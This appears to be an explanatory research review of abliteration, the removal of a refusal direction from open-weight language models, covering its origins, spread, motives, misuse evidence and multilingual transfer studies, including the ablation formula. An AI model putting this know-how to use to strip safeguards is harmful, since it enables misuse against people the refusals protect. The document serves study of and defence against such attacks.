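# Abliteration of open-weight models and how far it generalizes

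## What is abliteration, and where did it come from?

Abliteration is the practice of editing an open-weight language model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The edit removes a direction in the model's internal computations that underlies its refusals. It needs no new training and is permanent, so anyone who downloads the edited model gets one that answers most of the prompts the original would have refused. The practice dates from 2024.

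### Open weights and trained refusal

A language model's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. A May 2026 NPR story, carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, compared them to a machine's knobs and dials. Developers set the weights in two stages. Pretraining adjusts them until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

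Two common methods of post-training are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In RLHF, people judge the model's answers, a separate reward model is trained on their judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the preference data. With either method, if the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a polite refusal, the weights shift until a polite refusal becomes the likely output. The result is a weight-level safeguard, which exists only in the model's parameters, whereas a filter that a host runs on incoming and outgoing text sits outside the model.

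Whether a user can change a model's parameters depends on who holds the weights. Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude exchanges text with a model on a company's servers. They can rephrase the prompt as often as they like, but they can't change the parameters, and the company can screen the exchange or close the account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read every intermediate number it computes and overwrite any parameter, and the developer has no way of knowing. *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, from the University of Waterloo, reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could tamper with all of them.

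### Refusal as a direction

A model processes text in small chunks called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer also reads from and adds to a running activation called the residual stream. Later layers can therefore use what earlier layers added, and after the last layer the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

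A list of numbers is also a point in space, so we can talk about directions from it. For example, a screen stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue. None of these is "warmth", but warmth corresponds roughly to the direction of more red and less blue. A photo editor's warmth slider makes a picture warmer by moving every pixel in that direction. Subtracting the part of each pixel's color that lies along that direction removes the contrast between warm and cool but keeps light and shade. The arithmetic is the same in a language model's space, which has thousands of dimensions instead of three.

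The blog essay *Jailbreaking Any Open-Source Model in One Line* traces the idea that models represent meanings as directions to 2013 work on word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". It also describes a more relevant result from 2023, when researchers at Harvard found a direction for truthfulness inside a Llama model. Pushing activations along that direction while the model ran raised accuracy on a test of truthful answering from 32.5% to 65.1%. This showed that a direction could be used to change a model's behavior as well as to describe its activations.

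Refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, called the refusal direction. Removing it from the activations suppresses refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Abliteration changes the weights so that the model can no longer add to its activations along that direction.

### What abliteration is not

A jailbreak prompt is wording, such as a role-play scenario or a request in code, that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse. It does not change the model's weights, and a provider who notices it may be able to patch it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) therefore distinguishes jailbreaks from permanent changes to the weights. After such a change, a plain request is usually enough to get an answer that the original model would have refused to give.

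Fine-tuning on harmful data changes a model's weights by training it further, on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, until it imitates those answers. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model this way for under $200. Abliteration instead compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then uses a formula to change the weights, so it needs no example answers or further training.

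Both routes produce models that refuse less, and "uncensored" is used for both. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of public model and code repositories, applies the word to abliteration, fine-tuning and merging, which blends an uncensored model with others. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, instead describes uncensored models as less likely to refuse and abliterated models as having no guardrails at all. The second description is too strong, because abliterated models often still refuse some requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions an uploader who advertises an abliterated model as refusing 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests.

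Steering, the technique most closely related to abliteration, adds or subtracts a direction in the activations while the model runs. It also works with the refusal direction. Labonne (2024), in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, presents run-time removal and the weight edit as two ways to remove the same direction. In practice, steering needs extra software around the model and ends when that software stops. A weight edit changes the model file, so the edited model runs in ordinary programs and every copy carries the change.

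### From a finding to a practice

In 2024 the AI researcher Andy Arditi and his colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in the chat models they examined. They were studying how models work, but others could reuse their method. A developer who publishes under the name FailSpy adapted their code and released edited models. The word "abliteration" combines "ablate", the researchers' term for removing a component, with "obliterate", and it distinguished these models from the fine-tunes that people already called uncensored. Labonne published a widely read explanation in June 2024, crediting both FailSpy and the original researchers.

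For the next year and a half, the edit still took some knowledge of a model's internals. Then, in November 2025, a tool that automates the process was released. 10a Labs found that producers released about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. New base models were also arriving over this period, so the tool may not explain the whole rise. But it accounted for 132 originals in its first month, more than half the total, so the rise is unlikely to be a coincidence.

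NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. In September 2026, NCITE put the number at more than 5,000, up from none in 2023. Stokel-Walker gave a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, but that also includes models tagged "uncensored". Uploaders choose the tags themselves, so a count based on tags will miss edited models under other names and may count the same model several times. The figures are of the same order of magnitude and show steep growth since 2024, but the differences between them should not be given much weight.

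*Jailbreaking Any Open-Source Model in One Line* cites another count, about 8,600, directly after introducing abliteration, so readers may take it as a measure of how far that technique has spread. The count comes from Sokhansanj, who searched Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025 for repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words associated with removing safeguards, and found 8,608 after filtering. The results included fine-tunes, and "roleplay" was among the search terms, so the count is a rough upper bound on openly labelled modified models and weak evidence of how common abliteration is. The same repositories had about 43 million recorded downloads, roughly as many as one popular small model had by itself. Downloads can also overstate the number of users, since a person who sets up a new machine downloads the file again.

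The widest recent count, by 10a Labs, covers 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 are original uncensored models, 8,164 are copies that other people compressed to fit on consumer hardware, and the rest are merges and datasets. A language model sorted the repositories in a single pass, without a check against human labels, and 21% of the originals show no sign of which technique produced them. The count is therefore better evidence of the trend than of abliteration's exact share.

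The share of base models covered may be more informative than the totals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which compared refusal removal on older and newer models, found that other people had already published versions without refusals for nine of the ten base models it studied.

### Why people make these models

Some users turn to abliteration because they are irritated by over-refusal, in which safety training makes models refuse some innocent requests. Labonne granted that refusal matters for preventing misuse but objected that it makes a model less flexible and responsive. Others object to the restrictions on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops an automated abliteration tool, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that unrestricted models should not be available only to the powerful.

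People also edit models for security work. Those who defend computer systems want to reproduce an attacker's behaviour, and a model that refuses to write attack code is of limited help. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that uses this argument to sell access to edited models. Some security firms find such models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Law enforcement may also want to simulate attacks. Researchers edit models to study refusal itself, which is how the technique started.

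The evidence of misuse is real but patchy, because edited models run on private machines and leave no record with the developer, so nobody can observe their use directly. NPR collected anecdotes, including one from a cybercrime forum where a user recommended an abliteration tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) relays a finding by NCITE that extremists increasingly turn to models without guardrails. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), earlier research had shown criminals using uncensored models to power malicious services. The closest thing to a measurement comes from 10a Labs, which identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that build on uncensored models. Its classifier labelled 25% of them explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. This is a count of published applications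 rather than of harm caused, and many of them use fine-tuned models instead of abliterated ones.

### Measuring refusal, and the question of reach

Researchers measure how well an edit works by giving the model a set of harmful prompts. The compliance rate is the share of prompts the model answers, and residual refusal is the share it still refuses after the edit. The two add up to 100% only if every response is clearly an answer or a refusal, and edited models sometimes produce gibberish.

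Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones, counting partial answers as compliance and nonsense as non-compliance. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts and the modified ones with 80.0%. Because the modified models were made with a mixture of techniques, the 80.0% figure is not a success rate for abliteration.

Measuring refusals also requires deciding what counts as one. Searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" takes little compute, but it misses refusals worded differently, and an English phrase list doesn't work on Korean answers. Most larger studies therefore use a judge model, a separate model that labels each response as refusal or compliance. The choice of judge can change the result a lot. Sokhansanj compared five candidate judges with hand labels on 300 responses, and agreement on whether a response complied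 ranged from 68.3% to 99.7%. A gap that large between judges could easily hide a real difference between two edited models.

A high compliance rate on one test set also doesn't show how far the edit generalizes. The refusal direction comes from one model and one set of prompts, usually in English. Further tests can check whether an edit computed from English prompts also removes refusals in other languages, and whether it works for every kind of harmful request or mainly for those that resemble the original prompts. People also keep fine-tuning edited models for their own purposes, and this later training might or might not restore the refusals.

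## Does a direction computed from English disable refusal in other languages?

A refusal direction computed from English prompts mostly disables refusal in other languages too. In laboratory tests, removing it also removed most refusals in the other languages researchers tried. Results vary more among edited models that anyone can download. Some answer harmful prompts about equally often in every language tested, while others answer far fewer in German than in English. The effect is harder to measure in languages where the original model seldom refused, because there was little refusal to remove.

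### Refusal in other languages before any edit

Most of the evidence comes from one test set, PolyRefuse, which Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (NeurIPS 2025). They took Arditi and colleagues' English prompts and translated them with Google Translate into 13 languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. Each language has the same 572 harmful test prompts. To score an answer in another language, they translated it into English and gave it to a judge model, WildGuard.

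Before any edit, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters) complied with 1.9%, 9.6% and 0.4% of harmful prompts in English. Rates in Spanish and Italian were close to those in English on all three models. Rates in Korean were higher, at 29.2% for Llama, 23.4% for Qwen and 7.9% for Gemma. In Yoruba, which has 47 million speakers but little language technology, the rates were 82.9%, 74.0% and 56.6%.

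Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful prompts in it, but they apply this definition loosely. They flag every rate above 10% in their table, and Qwen exceeds that in ten of the 14 languages. Yet they treat two of those ten, German and Chinese, as safety-aligned and single out only Yoruba as misaligned. It is more useful to treat alignment as a matter of degree, with English at one end and Yoruba near the other.

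Models also refuse less often in other languages that, like Yoruba, have little text on the web. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The same three models, unedited, refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with more than 1% of the collection, 78.9% in those with 0.1 to 1%, and 43.9% in those with less. The last group contains Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

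A refusal in one of these languages may also have little to do with whether the prompt is harmful. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) similarly reports that, outside English, Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless prompts in all 11 languages tested, whereas Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful ones. A model's safeguard may therefore be weak in some languages and indiscriminate in others even before anyone edits the model.

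### What happens when researchers remove the English direction

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless English prompts. They then ran the model on the test prompts in all 14 languages, removing that direction during the run (directional ablation). They repeated this on Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models of several sizes.

Ablating the direction computed from English prompts substantially raised compliance in every language on every model tested, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had previously refused well across languages. It worked as well on Thai and Arabic as on Dutch, with no obvious difference between writing systems. Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, and this rose to 87%.

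After the ablation, Gemma still refused about one in eight harmful prompts in Yoruba, so their abstract's description of the transfer as near-perfect somewhat overstates the result for that language.

Subtracting any large component could stop a model from refusing simply by breaking it. Wang and colleagues computed candidate directions at different layers of the model, and to guard against such damage they rejected any whose removal changed the model's first-token probabilities too much. They also tried the reverse, adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B's activations, and compliance fell to 0% in most languages. General damage to the model would not explain why adding the same direction increases refusals. In Yoruba, compliance fell from 58% to 28%, a weaker but still clear effect.

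A direction computed from English prompts may not be the most effective one. Aziz and colleagues compared the English direction with one pooled from ten well-resourced languages, including English. On harmful prompts in those languages, removing the pooled direction suppressed refusal more than removing the English one did on Qwen and Gemma, and by about the same amount on Llama. Editing Qwen or Gemma with English prompts alone may therefore leave some refusals that a multilingual set would have removed.

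### Measuring the effect when there is little refusal left

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse; Thai and Polish have far more text and software. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (October 2026), Ivanova therefore added three more low-resource languages: Belarusian, a Slavic language close to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia; and Tajik, which is close to Persian but written in Cyrillic. She followed Wang and colleagues' procedure on one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

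Before any intervention, the model complied with 24.7% of the harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English. With the English direction removed, it complied with nearly all the prompts in all four languages.

The model already answered most of the Tajik prompts before the English direction was removed, so compliance could rise by only eight percentage points, and it rose by seven. The final rate alone would therefore overstate the direction's effect in Tajik, and the increase alone would understate it.

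Ivanova's solution is to divide the increase by the largest increase that was possible:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Here "before" and "after" are compliance rates between 0 and 1. Δ is 1 if the ablation removed every remaining refusal, 0 if it changed nothing, and negative if the model refuses more after the ablation. For Bashkir, Δ is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or about 0.81.

| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after | Increase | Δ |
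|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.049 | 0.998 | 0.949 | 1.00 |
| Belarusian | 0.247 | 0.998 | 0.751 | 1.00 |
| Bashkir | 0.879 | 0.977 | 0.098 | 0.81 |
| Tajik | 0.920 | 0.991 | 0.071 | 0.89 |

By this measure, the English direction works well in all three languages, and as well in Belarusian as in English. The same formula gives (0.87 − 0.57) / 0.43, or about 0.70, for Gemma-2-9B in Yoruba. That is the weakest of these results, though it comes from a different model.

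The measure rests on very few prompts when the starting rate is high. With 572 test prompts, Ivanova's rates correspond to a fall from about 431 refusals to 1 in Belarusian, from 69 to 13 in Bashkir and from 46 to 5 in Tajik. Her 95% confidence interval for Bashkir after the ablation runs from 0.965 to 0.988. Even if we treat the starting rate as exact, Δ could range from 0.71 to 0.90 for Bashkir, and the same calculation for Tajik gives 0.79 to 0.98. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between the two languages means little.

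Those last few refusals nearly disappeared when the refusal direction was removed, which suggests that most were real, though the judge could have mislabelled some odd answers. If all of them had been labelling errors unrelated to refusal, most should have remained.

Adding the direction gave a less uniform result. Compliance dropped to 0.01 in Belarusian, but only to 0.41 in Bashkir and 0.43 in Tajik. The English direction thus seems to account for most of the little refusal the model shows in Bashkir and Tajik, but adding it doesn't make the model refuse as reliably in those languages as it does in English. A developer who hoped to protect Tajik speakers by adding the direction would therefore have a harder time than an attacker, who only needs to remove it.

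### Edited models as people publish them

The experiments so far all changed activations while the model ran, not the weights. Editing the weights can have the same effect, but people who upload abliterated models choose their own prompts and directions, and their edits may be less thorough. Only direct tests can show how the uploaded models behave in other languages.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested two Llama models that someone else had abliterated, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They mainly wanted to restore refusals, but they first measured the abliterated models on 1,400 prompts in each of 12 European languages. They used attack success, the share of prompts that get a harmful answer. This is stricter than compliance because it excludes harmless answers that don't refuse.

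| Language | 8B unedited | 8B edited | 70B unedited | 70B edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 74.7% | 3.3% | 81.1% |
| Polish | 2.3% | 79.0% | 3.3% | 88.9% |
| Spanish | 2.9% | 73.5% | 1.0% | 76.2% |
| French | 1.6% | 49.7% | 0.9% | 55.1% |
| German | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.4% | 49.8% |
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 58.2% | 7.4% | 73.3% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 53.9% | 5.6% | 57.3% |
| Lithuanian | 15.4% | 41.9% | 4.9% | 50.4% |
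| Average of all 12 | 10.3% | 59.4% | 3.0% | 67.9% |

Attack success rose in every language on both models, so the edits worked in languages other than English, though not equally well in all of them. After the edits, attack success was higher in Polish than in English on both models. It was lowest in German on both, and French and Lithuanian were also well below English.

Some of these comparisons change under the headroom measure, Δ. On the 8B models, Δ is about 0.37 for Slovenian and 0.63 for Italian, although attack success after the edit is similar, at 58% and 64%. The gap in Δ arises because the unedited model already gave harmful answers to a third of the Slovenian prompts but to under 3% of the Italian ones. These values are rough, since nobody expects attack success to reach 100% even with no refusals left. Krasnodębska and colleagues also did not make the edits themselves, so their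 edited and unedited models may differ in other ways. They do not describe the prompts the editors used, although English is the usual choice.

One possible explanation for the German result is that the automatic judges mislabelled some answers. In a manual review of the dataset, a researcher read, in English translation, 100 answers per language from the edited 70B model that at least one judge had labelled unsafe. Of the English answers, 93 were dangerous, compared with only 57 of the German ones, and 28 of the German answers did not address the question at all. If the judges made the same mistake on the test set, the true German rate would be even lower than the one in the table. However, the review covered only answers already flagged as unsafe, so it could not find harmful German answers that the judges had missed.

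Results for German differ in a newer family of models, Google's Gemma 4. In *The most-jailbroken open Gemma 4 model*, the blogger gustipardo tested abliterated versions published within 48 hours of the original release in April 2026. The post covers three model sizes and seven languages: English, Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese, German, Arabic and Hindi. German had the highest compliance of the seven on the largest model and tied with Portuguese for the highest on the middle one. German is therefore unlikely to resist the edit in general. The resistance may come from the particular Llama edits, or from the German prompts that Krasnodębska and colleagues used.

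The 100 harmful prompts in each language were translated from the same English originals, and the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. Average compliance rose from 4.1% to 42.9% on the smallest model (about 2.3 billion effective parameters), from 10.7% to 68.1% on the middle one (about 4.5 billion), and from 13.1% to 64.4% on the largest (31 billion). The highest compliance rate for any language on any model was 74%.

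In Gemma 4, the English direction worked about as well in the other six languages as in English, but the edit was incomplete in all seven. On the smallest model, the rate of full compliance after the edit was between 39% and 47% in every language, so the model failed to comply fully with more than half of the prompts even in English. The range was similarly narrow on the middle model (64% to 74%) and the largest (60% to 71%).

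The post is useful evidence that a published edit of a 2026 model works across languages, but weak evidence about which languages it affects least. gustipardo treats an eight-point gap between Hindi and Spanish on the smallest model as clear, using a standard error of about 1.8 points, but that figure applies to the average over seven languages. For one language with 100 prompts, the standard error is closer to five points, so the gap could be chance. gustipardo also acknowledges that the test used one editing recipe and one judge, and that nobody checked the translations.

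### How the methods could distort these results

The high compliance rates come mainly from run-time ablation, which Wang and colleagues, Aziz and colleagues, and Ivanova all used. Only Krasnodębska and colleagues and gustipardo tested permanently edited models, and they found lower rates. Weaker edits could explain the difference. Researchers compare many candidate directions and keep the one that suppresses refusal most, but people who upload edited models may choose less carefully.

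Prompts and scoring differ as well. Krasnodębska and colleagues used prompts with slang, role play and other styles meant to get around refusals, and gustipardo didn't count partial answers as compliance. Ivanova's Belarusian results suggest how much scoring matters, since compliance after the ablation was 0.99 but attack success was 0.91. A gap that size would explain only part of the difference between the laboratory results and the published models. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of edit to the same model, with the same prompts and judge. gustipardo proposes this for Gemma 4 but has not done it.

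Translation errors are a bigger concern in the languages with the least data. If a translated prompt is garbled or loses its harmful meaning, the model may give a harmless answer that the judge records as compliance. Wang and colleagues checked for this by translating the prompts back into English and scoring their similarity in meaning to the originals. Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4; they give no scores for Japanese or Chinese. This check is imperfect because translating back can add errors or hide earlier ones.

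Ivanova reviewed her translations by hand, but she relied on Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than fluency in the target languages, and she was least confident about Bashkir. Even an accurate translation may be easier or harder for a model than the original, and *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* cautions that automatic screening can't establish that the two are equally difficult. Translated prompts also leave out requests that only make sense in a particular country or culture.

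Krasnodębska and colleagues had a model write the prompts in each language instead of translating them. Because the German and Polish prompts aren't versions of the same text, some of the difference between languages may come from the prompts.

Poor translation probably distorts the starting rates more than the effect of the edit. The model gets the same prompts before and after the edit, so a bad translation can't by itself produce a jump from 25% to nearly 100% in Belarusian. But it could make the model look less protected in Yoruba or Tajik than it is, which would also distort the estimate of how much the rate could rise in those languages.

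All five studies depend on automatic judges, which add another source of error. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, such judges often agreed poorly with human judges in languages other than English, particularly low-resource ones. The Yoruba figures suggest how large the problem could be. For unedited Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard measured 56.6% compliance from English translations, while the refusal rate Aziz and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o-mini implies 33.4%. The corresponding figures are 74.0% and 56.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 82.9% and 79.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the choice of judge is a likely cause of these gaps.

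Aziz and colleagues also compared their judge with human labels on 600 responses. The two agreed 92.5% of the time, and the judge mistook compliance for refusal more often than the reverse, so the reported compliance rates are probably somewhat low. Rates based on WildGuard could be too high, because Ivanova counts every response that isn't a refusal as compliance, including confused or irrelevant answers in Bashkir. The 92% compliance rate in Tajik therefore means that the unedited model rarely refused, but it doesn't show how often the model gave a usable answer.

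## Why does the direction carry across languages, and when does it fail?

A refusal direction computed from one language usually works in others because models seem to share much of their internal processing across languages. The difference between a harmful and a harmless request points in nearly the same direction whether the request is in German or Thai. A direction computed from a language in which the model rarely refuses works much less well. The model may represent refusal differently in that language, but it is at least as likely that researchers had too few refusals to estimate the direction accurately.

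### How similar the directions need to be

Researchers usually estimate a refusal direction by difference-in-means, averaging a model's activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Doing this separately with German and English prompts gives a direction for each language. We can compare the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

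Directional ablation subtracts from an activation x its component along a unit direction r:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Let r and g be unit vectors for the English and German directions, and let c be their cosine, r · g. Ablating r turns g into g − cr, which has length √(1 − c²). If c is 0.9, the remaining length is 0.44, so the ablation removes more than half of the German direction's length. If c is 0.5, 0.87 remains. Removing 90% of the length would require a cosine of about 0.995.

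The refusal rate may not fall in proportion to this length. If a model refuses only when the signal along some direction passes a threshold, halving the signal could stop almost every refusal. The difference between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts also reflects topic and vocabulary, not just refusal. If the English and German directions share only the part that triggers refusal, ablating the English one could stop German refusals even though the cosine is modest. A high cosine is therefore good evidence that an ablation will carry over, but an ablation may also carry over when the cosine is low.

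### Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai

English directions might work in other languages only because most training text is in English. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a direction from any safety-aligned language works in the others. They computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts, which differ in language family and script, and ablated each one in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

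Directions from all three source languages raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages on every model. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from about 58% to over 90%, slightly higher than with the English direction. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well.

These results show that the languages share a direction, but they don't show whether that direction is language-neutral or essentially English. Earlier research suggests that models often use English as an intermediate step when processing other languages. If a model converts a Thai request into something close to its English representation, Thai prompts will also yield an English-like direction.

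Wang and colleagues then calculated the cosine similarity between the refusal direction from each source language and the difference-in-means vectors of the other languages at every layer. The similarity was consistently high around the layers that had supplied the most effective directions. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions, with arrows from harmless to harmful prompts that were roughly parallel across languages. The cosines are better evidence than the plots, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two loses most of the information and the arrows are only illustrative.

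### Why unedited models still answer harmful prompts in some languages

The unedited Llama-3.1-8B complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, and a shared direction doesn't explain why. Wang and colleagues argue that the direction exists in most languages, but that harmful and harmless prompts lie too close together for the model to tell them apart reliably.

They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from prompts of the same kind and b its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The prompt's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the overall score is the average over all prompts. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means tighter, more distinct groups.

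| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.288 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.230 |

English has the highest silhouette score on all three models, as the explanation predicts. But Yoruba comes second on Llama and Qwen, well above German, even though these models answer most harmful prompts in Yoruba and few in German. Wang and colleagues argue that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even if the groups are close together. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the separation their explanation depends on.

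Their other evidence is more persuasive. On their maps, the harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones it refused. In six languages, they calculated the average difference in activations between the answered and refused harmful prompts. Subtracting this difference from the activations of answered prompts cut compliance from 100% to 25% or less in every case, and often to zero. Adding it to the activations of refused prompts raised compliance from zero to between 20% and 100%. A harmful prompt's position in this space therefore affects whether the model refuses.

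Aziz and colleagues measured that position as the component of each prompt's activation along a refusal direction pooled from ten well-resourced languages. They calculated the AUC, the probability that this component is higher for a randomly chosen harmful prompt than for a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most of their 23 languages had an AUC above 0.85, including some in which the model usually failed to refuse, and the lowest values were still far above chance.

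But harmful prompts tended to score lower in low-resource languages than in well-resourced ones, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5. If harmful English prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 1, it refuses only the harmful ones. If harmful prompts in another language score about 4 and harmless ones about −3, the gap is just as wide, but the model answers them all.

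A shift like this explains many of the failures better than poor separation does, but the high AUCs may make the models look more capable than they are. The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions, so a model could tell many of them from the harmful prompts by topic alone. Harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, known as hard negatives, are a tougher test. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that with hard negatives, models' representations of harmfulness are worse in lower-resource languages.

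Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) also used closely matched prompts in *Minionese*. They paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless version of similar structure and length, then translated the pairs into 17 other languages. They grouped all 18 languages, including English, into four tiers by how much training data exists. A simple classifier trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Aya-Expanse-8B reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in the top three tiers. In Yoruba and Zulu, both in the lowest tier, the AUC fell towards chance in the later layers.

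In languages with a moderate amount of training data, the model probably distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal is often too weak to trigger a refusal. The model may not distinguish them well in languages with the least data.

### Adding the direction to strengthen refusal

If the refusal signal is merely too weak, adding the refusal direction should restore refusals. Wang and colleagues found that adding the German or Thai direction worked about as well as adding the English one, reducing compliance to near zero in most languages but not in Yoruba. Ivanova found that adding the English direction is also only partly effective in Bashkir and Tajik.

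The effect in Tajik may be partial in part because too little of the direction was added. When Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of the pooled direction to Qwen2.5-7B, refusals peaked at larger amounts in lower-resource languages than in well-resourced ones. An amount that is enough for Belarusian may therefore be too small for Tajik, so the partial effect doesn't show that the direction is irrelevant in Tajik.

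Adding more of the direction to every prompt would also make the model refuse harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on activations from well-resourced languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. While the model runs, they add the direction if the classifier labels a prompt harmful and remove it otherwise. Across six low-resource languages and three models, this raised the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate on harmless prompts rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

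The calibration mattered most for Llama. Without examples in the target language, the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts shrank from 26.6 to 19.0 percentage points, so the intervention made the model worse. With the examples, the gap grew to 41.5 points.

The remaining failures had different causes in the two models. On Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered. On Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered, but adding the direction didn't make the model refuse them. For those prompts, either the amount added was still wrong or refusal in these languages depends on something besides this direction.

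### Languages that make poor sources

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues used only source languages in which the models usually refuse. Ivanova repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B with directions from Belarusian, in which the model usually refuses, and from Bashkir and Tajik, in which it rarely does. The table gives compliance rates in each target language.

| Source of the ablated direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
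|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Bashkir | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Tajik | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Ablating the Belarusian direction raised compliance to between 0.90 and 0.97 in every target language. The effect on Bashkir is hard to detect, though, because compliance there was already 0.88, which falls within the new rate's confidence interval of 0.87 to 0.92. Ablating the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English and made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, the opposite of what was expected.

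Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance from 0.25 to 0.72 in Belarusian, about 63% of the largest possible increase, and from 0.05 to 0.33 in English, so it must contain a good part of whatever controls refusal in those languages. Ablating the Bashkir direction produced about a quarter of the largest possible increase in Belarusian.

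The model also separates harmful from harmless prompts better in some languages than in others. The silhouette score is 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. Refusal rates follow nearly the same order, as Wang and colleagues' explanation would predict, although their own scores for Yoruba did not fit that explanation. The disagreement may be partly due to the model, since Ivanova used a larger Qwen than they did.

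Only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one. At the layer the English direction came from, its cosine similarity with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01. The similarity peaked at later layers for Bashkir and at somewhat earlier ones for Tajik. These languages may therefore carry a related signal at a different depth in the network, which a comparison at one layer would miss.

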